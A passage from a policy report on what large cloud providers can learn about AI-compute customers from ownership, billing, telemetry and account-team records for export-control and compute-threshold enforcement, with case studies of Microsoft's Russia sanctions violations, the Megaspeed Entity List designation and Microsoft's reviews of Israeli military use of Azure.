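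Most of the sales were in Russia or Crimea, and many went through resellers. OFAC (2023) describes one such arrangement, in which Microsoft's Russian subsidiary and a reseller looked for customers together and negotiated bulk agreements with them. The customer then settled the final price and signed a supply contract with the reseller. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller billed the customer. A Microsoft salesperson in Moscow might therefore have known the customer well, even though the Irish subsidiary invoiced only the reseller.

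After the sale, Microsoft kept providing services to companies it had never billed, because customers downloaded and activated the software through servers in the United States and Ireland. OFAC found that in some programs the resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the end customers, and that Microsoft did not get it any other way.

After Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian company, employees in Russia arranged orders for it under a different name. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes similar conduct in seven transactions involving two Russian organizations on the Entity List. Employees placed some orders in the names of unlisted parties and added other licenses to the agreements of unlisted affiliates. Microsoft admitted this conduct in its settlement with the Commerce Department.

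In other cases the reseller named the customer, but Microsoft still missed the connection to a sanctioned party. Its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in separate databases. It also did not identify companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, or recognize sanctioned parties' names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, although many Russian and Chinese customers had supplied their details in those scripts. This casts doubt on BIS's later assumption that companies already analyze ownership for the Treasury, at least for the 2010s.

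Microsoft eventually identified many of the end customers, but only by reviewing thousands of old transactions, researching ownership and hiring more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read correspondence. Because this took far more than a calculation that staff could run on existing records, end customers don't qualify as "can be worked out".

The case is a limited guide to AI computing because it concerned software licenses, and the sales averaged only about $9,000 each. A reseller ordering $20 million of AI chips a year would attract much more attention, if only because the provider has to find the machines.

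Microsoft has also changed its systems to collect information when an outside party first contacts it and to screen that information continuously instead of once per transaction. Before Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, a special team reviewed the final customer and the deal structure for Russian service contracts. Under Microsoft's main reseller program for Azure, the reseller now sets up a separate account for each customer and gives Microsoft the customer's name and address.

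None of this helps if a reseller runs everything in its own account and rents out parts of it, because the provider then sees one very large customer. The provider also sees one customer when a company lets its affiliates use its account. Google's contract allowed Snap to do this without listing the affiliates.

### Megaspeed and the question of who used the chips

A current dispute over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that obtained Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to establish who is using AI chips. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American officials opened an inquiry in 2024 because they suspected that Megaspeed might have routed restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would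 not sell to, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS will presumptively refuse licenses for exports to them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. BIS can list a company without proving that it broke the law, as long as specific facts give BIS reasonable cause to believe that the company poses such a risk.

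*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex is one of the seven listed companies. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still under way when Liang (2026) wrote *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

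Megaspeed owns Speedmatrix, a company also on the list, according to Malaysian company filings cited in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed owns Speedmatrix | Malaysian company filings | Documented |
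| Speedmatrix operated chips in Malaysia for Alibaba | The New York Times | Press report |
| Megaspeed may have routed restricted chips to China | US investigators | Suspicion under investigation |
| The seven companies pose a significant risk of diversion | BIS | Official judgment about risk, which Alibaba is contesting for Apex |

Investigators suspect that restricted chips were shipped to China without a license, which would break export law. The press report instead describes chips running in Malaysia for a Chinese company. That generally did not require a license before 19 November 2026, so the report would not by itself show a violation, even if it is accurate.

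If the report is accurate, a data center operator checking who owned Speedmatrix would have found its parent, Megaspeed, in Singapore, but not Alibaba, which reportedly used the chips but did not own the company running them. An ownership check on Apex would have led to Alibaba.

The case also shows that public lists can come late. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS listed it, but Nvidia's list was internal. A data center operator that screened Megaspeed against the Entity List in October 2026 would have found no match. Malaysia's investment agency is now telling data center operators not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

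BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says it has no record of such a company, data center operator or tenant there. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. A provider that searched only BIS's entries for Indonesia could miss it.

The public allegations are mostly about chips that Megaspeed and its affiliates obtained and ran, so they are not evidence of what any hyperscaler has on file. But a hyperscaler that rents a cluster to a regional cloud company is in much the same position as the data center operator. It knows its tenant, and perhaps the tenant's parent, but has to rely on the tenant for the names of the people using the machines.

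### The marks for owners and other end users

The marks again assume a large customer that pays by invoice, or a reseller of similar size. The owners of a company listed on a stock market still count as missing until somebody saves the public filing. This takes minutes, whereas an offshore fund's investors may stay unknown after months of work.

| Item and fact | Mark | When the provider refreshes it |
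|---|---|---|
| 3. Immediate parent company | Held and checked if a credit report or register search shows it, held but unchecked if only the customer has named it, otherwise missing | At credit review, or when the customer reports a change of control |
| 3. Ultimate parent and its headquarters | Held and checked if a credit report traces the whole group, otherwise usually missing | At credit review, if at all |
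| 3. People who own at least 25 percent | Missing | Never |
| 3. People with substantial control but few shares | Missing, except for managers the provider happens to know | Never |
| 3. Whether sanctioned parties own at least half | Missing, unless the provider's screening service tracks ownership and finds a match | When the service updates its data |
| 10. Names of a reseller's clients | Held but unchecked if the reseller sets up an account for each, otherwise missing | When the reseller adds or changes an account |
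| 10. Affiliates using the customer's account | Missing, unless the customer has named them | When the customer reports a change |
| 10. Sublessees and clients of the customer itself | Missing | Never |

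## Usage and billing records: how much computing, and of what kind

Large cloud providers charge big customers for the chips they rent, so they know how many each customer rented and when, usually to the hour, even when they don't know who owns the customer. These records are good evidence of how much computing a customer had, but weaker evidence of what the customer did with it.

### What a provider meters

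The price of AI computing depends on the type, number and region of the machines, the hours of use, and whether the machines share a fast network that lets them work as one cluster. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill for on-demand machines in units of a second to an hour, and for reserved machines in units of a day to several months. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

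A customer that reserves 16,000 chips for 90 days pays for all of them even if half sit idle, so reserved hours show how much computing the customer could have used. The total in dollars is less useful because private discounts obscure how many chips it covers, so staff need the itemized usage.

Providers collect a second set of data to keep the machines working. Engineers watch power use and traffic between machines, for example, to find faults before they ruin a customer's job. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues sorted all this data by whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could falsify it.

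| Data | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address and IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data, such as machine type and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, which would probably slow it down |
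| Machine data, such as how busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| The customer's code, training data and settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

They drew on the privacy policies of AWS, Google, Microsoft and three smaller providers, public data, and six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They did not list Oracle's policy among their sources. Privacy policies can overstate what a company collects, and no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage. No later survey seems to have replaced theirs, so the table is the best public account, though it is nearly three years old.

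The row on machine data is probably the most out of date. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that are available on every recent NVIDIA chip, including power, temperature and memory use. Taking them once a second does not noticeably slow the customer's work, so a provider has little reason to object on that ground. It may have trouble getting access, though, if the customer rents whole machines and runs its own operating system on them. Storage is also a problem, because nine readings a second from each of 16,000 chips come to about 1.1 trillion in 90 days. A provider that collects them probably keeps averages and deletes the raw readings fairly soon.

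### From a bill to the size of a training run

Suppose a bill shows 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. That is 16,000 × 90 × 24, or 34.56 million chip-hours.

To convert hours into operations, staff need the chip's speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some arithmetic because certain numbers in the model are zero. Developers do not normally train large models that way. A footnote in an NVIDIA H100 datasheet (2024) gives the speed without sparsity as half the listed figure, or about 989 trillion. Multiplying 34.56 million hours by 3,600 seconds an hour and by 989 trillion operations a second gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

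This total is an upper limit, because chips in a real training run spend time waiting for data, for each other and for engineers to replace broken parts. If they average 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the total is 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110, they would have to average 81 percent for three months, which is not realistic.

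A provider might therefore record this customer as safely under the threshold, but it would be assuming the customer trained with 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

| Number format | Operations at theoretical peak | Operations at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |

A run entirely in 8-bit numbers would cross the threshold at about 41 percent utilization. Developers usually keep some steps in a more precise format, so few would get the full doubling. The bill does not show which format they used, so the same 34.56 million chip-hours could be well below the threshold or almost exactly at it.

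The word "utilization" can also mislead. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that utilization during training often approaches 80 percent, but that figure probably measures something different from the 40 percent above. Monitoring software commonly counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if the program uses only part of the chip's arithmetic capacity. An analyst who used 80 percent in the 16-bit calculation would get 9.8 × 10²⁵, double the likely total, and might start an unnecessary inquiry.

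Heim and colleagues suggest ways to replace the assumption with measurements. A provider could count the instructions each chip executes or measure the data moving in and out of its memory. It could also estimate the work from power use, though less precisely, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even an exact count would cover everything the customer ran, but a training threshold applies to one model. The customer may have trained ten models, or trained one for a month and then served it to the public. Network records can narrow this down. If the 16,000 chips formed four groups of 4,000 that never exchanged data, no single run could have used more than a quarter of them, and the 16-bit ceiling falls to 3.1 × 10²⁵. But the records may not show whether a group spent 90 days on one model or 30 days on each of three.

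### The 2026 threshold, counted in chips

The November 2026 rule avoids most of this uncertainty because its threshold of 12 million TPP measures speed, not work done. TPP is calculated without sparsity, using whichever of a chip's number formats gives the highest result. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. License applicants already add up the TPP of every chip to get an aggregate figure, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile. By that method, the threshold is about 758 H100s.

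Far fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. NVIDIA now sells them in racks of 72, and each generation is faster with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists a GB200 rack at 720,000 trillion operations a second without sparsity, or 10,000 trillion per chip. Multiplying that by four bits gives 40,000 TPP per chip. The other figures below use the same calculation, with data from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*. A chip's official classification could differ slightly.

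| Chip or system | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | 72-chip racks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | — |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 |

The Vera Rubin row uses NVIDIA's training speed, which the company marks as excluding sparsity. NVIDIA also lists a higher speed for inference (running a finished model), without that mark. If officials counted the higher figure, a single rack would come to 14.4 million TPP, which is over the threshold.

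This threshold covers far smaller customers than a limit of 10²⁶ operations does. At 40 percent utilization using 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict computing that Chinese companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, so it is concerned with more than the size of a single training run.

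To apply the rule, staff need hourly usage records for each data center or group of linked data centers, because a monthly total doesn't show how many chips ran at once. An invoice for 547,200 H100 hours in a 30-day month could mean that the customer ran 760 chips all month, which is almost exactly the threshold, or 2,280 chips for ten days, which is three times the threshold. Staff also have to add up the usage of all accounts that belong to companies with a Chinese parent, and metering data don't show which accounts those are.

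### Telling training from serving a model

For proposals about training, a provider has to find out whether the chips were training a model or serving one to users. Heim and colleagues expected these two uses to differ in several ways in a provider's records.

The simplest sign that a customer is planning a large training run is the scale of its request. Some researchers thought in 2024 that a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning one. Scale is a good way to decide which customers to look at, but it can't show for certain what the chips are for, since a company with a popular chatbot may need as many chips to run it as it used to train it.

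Network traffic is better evidence of the kind of computing a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and keep exchanging results in regular patterns, while little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A chatbot typically runs as many copies of a model, each on its own small group of chips. These groups exchange little data with each other, but requests from users arrive all day.

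Training and inference also differ in power use. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, so measured by the hour it looks like the steady load of a factory, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes. Inference power rises and falls with demand. This contrast depends on how often the provider measures power. Measured by the second, a training cluster can drop from nearly full power toward 20 to 25 percent and recover just as fast, so a provider that looked for a flat line in second-by-second data would miss training runs.

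Chips in a training run also tend to reach peak power draw at the same time. A study of cloud data centers, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), found that the room to add machines without overloading the power supply was about 3 percent for training and 21 percent for inference.

Providers can use such signals much more easily than an outsider with one electricity meter for a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site's power as one dominant training run plus many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which produce weak signals of the same kind. A hyperscaler doesn't have to separate the jobs within the total if it has readings for each machine, because it knows which customer rented which machine.

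### How accurate are the classifiers?

Researchers have trained software to classify workloads from this sort of data. Heim and colleagues cite work that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy, using records from an MIT computing cluster, but they give three reasons for caution. Researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. The workloads also ran on few types and sizes of machine. Finally, a 5 percent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

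Rahman and Tajdari did better, with a classifier that judged from 30 seconds of data whether a chip was training a model and was right 98.2 percent of the time. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of NVIDIA chip, including the H100 and the newer B200, and took nine readings a second from each chip. The classifier also worked on types of chip it had not seen before. It was less accurate when customers disguised their training, and much less accurate when they knew how the classifier worked.

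No machine in the tests had more than eight chips, however, and all the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, compared with 34.56 million on the bill above. The small scale may matter less than these figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, because traffic between the chips added to the evidence, and a cluster of 16,000 chips produces much more of that traffic. But other things also change at that size, such as how often machines fail and how many jobs share the cluster, and none of these tests used a hyperscaler's real customers.

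The classifier wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the 30-second stretches without training as training. A customer that only served a chatbot for 90 days would produce 259,200 such stretches, and at that rate the classifier would flag about 7,900 of them. A provider using it would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only to a long run of them. That works if the errors are scattered at random, but waiting longer won't help if one customer's unusual software triggers false alarms every time.

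In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They used 930 five-second recordings of the electric current in a chip's power supply, taken with a special probe at ten million readings a second. Cloud providers have no ordinary reason to install such probes, so the result is evidence about what a future inspector could do, not about what existing records contain.

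*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become too alike to separate reliably. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates many answers (inference) and then learns from the ones that scored well (training). A provider could see both patterns on the same cluster and have trouble telling how much of the computing counts as training.

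The November 2026 rule treats training and serving alike but exempts commercial recommender systems, so even a perfect training detector would not show whether the rule covers a customer's work. An online retailer trains and serves its recommender, just as a chatbot developer trains and serves its model, and the detector could not tell the two apart. The provider would probably have to ask the customer or find the answer in its own sales and support records.

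### Computing the provider cannot see

A provider can't measure work done on chips that a customer owns or rents elsewhere, though a contract may contain a promise about how the customer will divide its spending. This weakens every calculation so far. Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 H100s for 90 days at AWS, then 90 days at Google and 90 days at Oracle. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit numbers, each company sees 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, although training the model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ in total.

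Heim and colleagues propose recording the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example, AWS could calculate that the customer would reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months if it stayed, and could start its checks on that basis. The amount of data leaving the cluster is another possible clue, because the customer has to move the half-trained model somewhere, though an ordinary backup would look much the same.

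Looking at the rate does not help when a customer splits its chips among several providers at the same time. A company renting 700 H100s from each of three hyperscalers has 33 million TPP in total, but each hyperscaler sees only 11 million and could reasonably conclude that the customer was under the 2026 threshold. It would be hard to spread one tightly connected training run over three companies' networks, but not to spread three separate projects or three copies of a chatbot.

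Rahman and Tajdari point out that efforts to catch a customer splitting a training run across providers depend on each provider recognizing its own part as training. The providers would then have to share information, which antitrust law may restrict. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested using private set intersection, which lets two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. AWS and Google, for example, could learn that they shared a large customer without showing each other the rest of their customers.

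The comparison would work only if the customer's name or number matched on both lists. A company that signed with AWS through a Singapore subsidiary and with Google through an Irish one would not show up unless both providers had recorded the parent. The method also can't reveal chips that the customer owns.

Heim and Egan also wanted Commerce to collect figures every six months on how much computing providers had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from China, for instance, might suggest that developers were splitting up their work. Collecting the figures would take little extra work, because providers probably track them already. But they would show only the country, not the particular customer.

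### The marks for amount, workload and computing elsewhere

The marks assume that the provider still has the itemized usage and that its staff know which accounts belong to the customer. The customer with 16,000 H100s has 253 million TPP, about 21 times the limit in the 2026 rule, so no plausible error would put it under that limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, whether the same customer exceeded it could depend on the number format it used, and the provider would have to ask the customer which one that was.

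| Item and fact | Mark | When the provider refreshes it |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Type and number of chips, hours and region | Held and checked | Continuously |
| 7. Highest TPP the customer had at one time | Can be worked out from hourly records | Whenever staff run the calculation |
| 7. Ceiling on total operations | Can be worked out | Whenever staff run the calculation |
| 7. Whether one training run crossed a threshold | Can be worked out if the ceiling is below the threshold, otherwise usually missing | Whenever staff run the calculation |
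| 9. Whether the chips are mainly training or serving a model | Can probably be worked out for a large, undisguised workload if the provider keeps cluster data, otherwise missing | Continuously, until the provider deletes the data |
| 9. Share of computing that counts as training when the customer mixes the two | Missing | Never |
| 9. Whether the workload is a commercial recommender system | Missing from usage records | Never |
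| 11. Chips the customer owns | Missing | Never |
| 11. Chips the customer rents from other providers | Missing | Never |

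## Account teams and support tickets: what staff learn about the customer's work

Large providers assign staff to their biggest customers. Usage records can't show whether a retailer is training a product recommender or a chatbot, but the provider's account manager may well know from meetings where the retailer explained the project. What these staff record about a customer's plans depends on what they needed to know at the time.

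### Who deals with a large customer

A customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars usually deals with at least four kinds of employee at the provider, though their titles vary. For example, Microsoft's customer success account managers do a similar job to technical account managers at AWS and Google.

- The account manager is a salesperson. For each possible sale, the manager records the project, its expected value, the likely signing date and often the competitor that might win it. AWS wants similar details from outside firms that bring it business. When such a firm registers a deal, it describes the customer's business problem and estimates how much the customer will spend each month.
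- The solutions architect is an engineer who helps the customer design its system, often before it signs. The architect draws diagrams, estimates costs and keeps the results of trial runs. To recommend chips for training, an architect needs to know roughly how big the model is and how soon the customer wants it.
- The technical account manager helps keep the service running after the sale, usually for customers on the more expensive support plans. This person holds regular calls with the customer and keeps a list of open problems and planned changes.
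- The support engineer works on one fault at a time and writes in the ticket for that fault.

These employees also learn a lot that never ends up in a searchable file. They talk to the customer's engineers by phone and in shared chat channels, and some visit the customer's offices every week.

### Architecture reviews and launch plans

Providers offer reviews of how customers have set up their systems. AWS has an online tool for this, based on its Well-Architected Framework. The customer enters a name and short description of the system, then answers questions on operations, security, reliability, performance, cost and sustainability by ticking the good practices it follows. The tool then lists the remaining risks. An AWS architect may go through the questions with the customer.

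The security questions are relevant to the twelfth item on the checklist, safety and security practices. They cover who can get into the system, how the customer would notice an intruder and how it encrypts its data. AWS also publishes question sets for machine learning, and in late 2025 it added one on responsible AI. But the reviews are voluntary and the customer supplies most of the answers, so a developer with careless security can skip the review or tick every box.

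When helping a customer plan a product launch, a provider's engineers may ask for the date, the expected peak traffic, the parts of the system most likely to fail and whom to call at night. If a company says it expects five million people to use its new chatbot from 3 March, the provider learns weeks in advance that some of the company's chips will be serving a model. Network traffic would not show this until the users arrived. After the launch, though, nobody has much reason to update the plan.

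### Asking for more chips

A quota is the maximum a customer's account may use. It doesn't reserve capacity, so a customer with a quota for 2,000 chips may find that the provider has none free. New accounts often have a quota of zero for the best AI chips, partly because thieves use stolen payment cards to mine cryptocurrency on expensive machines.

To request a higher quota at AWS, customers choose a machine type and region and enter the amount they want. AWS usually approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to support staff, who may ask what the customer plans to run. Google's form has a box for describing the request. Azure handles some requests automatically and has customers open a support ticket for the rest.

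The providers use different units on these forms. AWS and Azure count virtual processor cores, while Google counts AI chips. A machine with eight H100s has 192 virtual cores on AWS and 96 on Azure, so a customer that wants 2,000 H100s asks AWS for 48,000 cores or Azure for 24,000. A compliance employee who compared the raw figures would think the AWS customer wanted twice as many chips as the Azure customer.

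When a form asks for a reason, the staff who read it mainly want to know whether the provider has the machines and whether the customer will pay. "Training a language model for customer service" is a good enough answer for that. A developer building a model to write malicious software could give the same answer, and staff would ordinarily have no reason to doubt it.

Customers can make some purchases without giving a reason. For example, AWS sells fixed-term reservations called Capacity Blocks, and the booking form has no question about purpose. The customer picks the machines and dates and pays in advance. One block can contain up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s. Two full blocks at once would come to 16.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Larger reservations normally go through the account team, whose staff ask about timing, location and networking and usually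 hear something about the project.

Requests for chips are useful mainly because they come early. If a customer using 512 chips asks in March for 8,192 by June, the provider learns of the planned expansion months before it appears in metered usage. Egan and Heim wanted providers to notice customers asking for more than their project should need, and quota requests are a natural place to look. But these requests are unreliable forecasts, because customers who fear a shortage ask for more chips than they expect to use.

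### An invented support ticket

A customer opening a support ticket selects the affected service and region, describes the problem and its urgency, and attaches files. The attachments often contain more information than the description. Engineers commonly ask for error logs, the output of NVIDIA's diagnostic program and the script that started the job. Customers have good reason to send these, because a stalled cluster of 2,048 chips wastes about $6,000 an hour at $3 per chip-hour.

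The ticket below is invented, as is the company, Brackwater AI. Engineers call each machine a node, and each node here has eight H100s.

| Part of the ticket | Contents |
|---|---|
| Opened | 14 October 2026, 03:12 |
| Urgency | Production system down |
| Service and region | H100 machines, Ohio |
| Subject | Training job hangs on 256 nodes |
| Description | The job stops after about 40 minutes on 256 nodes. The same code runs fine on 128. It began after you replaced six nodes last night. The run started on 14 September and has to finish by 30 November, when our reservation ends. |
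| Software | PyTorch, with NVIDIA's NCCL library for communication between chips |
| Attachments | Error log, diagnostic reports from two nodes, launch script |
| Line in the error log | An operation gathering 856 million numbers timed out after 600 seconds |
| Folder named in the script | helix-v3 |
| Resolution | Replaced a faulty network card in node 173. Job resumed. |

The provider already knew from its metering that Brackwater was renting 2,048 chips. Staff learn from the ticket that all of them were working on one training job, which they could otherwise only infer from network traffic. The ticket also includes the schedule. A run on 2,048 H100s for the 77 days from 14 September to 30 November could perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, so this run alone cannot reach 10²⁶.

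The error log also contains a clue to the model's size. Developers often split a large model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training, across many chips and gather them one layer at a time. If Brackwater does this, one layer has 856 million parameters. A model with 80 such layers would have about 68 billion parameters, and one with 40 would have about 34 billion. The log doesn't show how many layers there are, but the launch script might.

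The ticket does not show what the model is for. The folder name "helix-v3" might suggest biology, but an engineer may have just liked the word. The script may give the training data's location but not its contents. Nobody at the provider could learn the model's abilities from the ticket because the model isn't finished, and Brackwater may not know them yet either. The support engineer could find the faulty network card without knowing the model's purpose, data or abilities.

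### Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft's two 2025 reviews of the Israeli military's use of Azure are the best public test of how much a provider can learn from its own files. The allegations concerned stored phone calls and AI services, not a large training run. But Microsoft was trying to find out what a large customer was doing without opening the customer's data, and a provider would have the same difficulty with a secretive AI developer.

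In May 2025, after press reports and employee complaints about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

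On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. The investigation reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

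Many of the leaked documents were the sort of notes an account team writes. According to the Guardian, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Records of the meeting refer to "sensitive workloads", and the commander does not seem to have mentioned phone calls. Other documents suggest that Microsoft's engineers understood that the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio files. The engineers were in touch with the unit every day in early 2022 and were told not to name it.

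Staff in Israel may have known more. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes an intelligence source who said the unit was not supposed to tell them exactly what the project was. But the unit had told them it was running out of server space for audio files, and the source thought the rest was easy to guess.

The documents also showed that the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. The reporters equated this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies about 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for music files. Phones usually compress calls to about a tenth of that rate, so the same space could have held far more hours of calls. But storage meters measure only the amount of data, so the figure doesn't show whether any of it was calls. The reporters could not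 tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had no information about what the unit stored. It said it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. It also said Nadella had attended only the last ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it had never worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

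### The second review

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to examine the Guardian's allegations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees six weeks later. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) lists the records examined as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, "among other records". Nobody opened the ministry's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to do so in this kind of investigation.

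The investigators found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the storage and AI services they covered. A subscription is a separately billed part of a customer's account, so Microsoft could switch off some services and leave the rest running. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that internal Microsoft data had linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

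Press reports described the finding more strongly than Smith did. AP reported that the review had determined the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had broken its terms of service. Smith did not tell employees that Microsoft had confirmed what the files contained, and it would have been hard to confirm this without opening them.

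Microsoft also investigated its own staff. The head of its Israeli sales office left the company in May 2026, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that a team from headquarters had examined the sales department that served the Ministry of Defense. Some at Microsoft claimed that the Israeli managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* also reports that the inquiry looked at whether local employees had fully informed the company's leaders. Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report and has not published any findings about individual employees.

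Microsoft announced in June 2026 that the review was complete, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed. The summary contains no storage figures and does not identify the particular documents that supported the findings.

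The company promised five changes:

- It will improve its reviews of national security work before signing contracts.
- It will look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security as projects and events change.
- It will give employees more guidance on acceptable use and on when to raise a question with specialists.
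- It will give employees more ways to report concerns, including a form that they can fill in anonymously.

Security clearances may matter most for account records, because an employee cleared by a foreign government may learn what a customer is doing and be forbidden to record it or tell headquarters. Microsoft does not say that this happened in Israel.

### How much the records answered

Microsoft found part of the answer in its records, but only after reporters had told the company where to look. In May the reviewers had the broad question of whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, but by August the investigators had a particular unit, type of file and country to look into. Microsoft had been billing for the storage in the Netherlands all along, but the amount alone gave nobody a reason to suspect that the files were recordings of phone calls.

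Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. That is probably true of the recordings themselves, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the May review found nothing, since the reporters also used Microsoft's own documents. Some of those documents suggested that engineers expected audio files from an intelligence agency. The reviewers either did not see those documents or did not recognize what they meant.

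*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a June 2026 article by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, argues that the May review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees told interviewers the least. This explanation is consistent with the later inquiry into the Israeli office, but Microsoft has not confirmed it. The article also cites a Guardian report that Microsoft provided about 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, to Israeli military intelligence units during the war. That is roughly ten people working full time for a year. Work on that scale normally produces timesheets, tickets and a lot of email, so a lack of records is unlikely to explain the review's finding.

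Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argues that Microsoft already had ample reason to look harder, given years of reports by the United Nations, human rights groups and the press. If that is right, Microsoft could have known that this customer was high-risk without the Guardian's reporting. It could have asked the unit in 2021 what the "sensitive workloads" were and refused to continue without an answer. But reports about a customer's general conduct would not have led investigators to particular files in the Netherlands.

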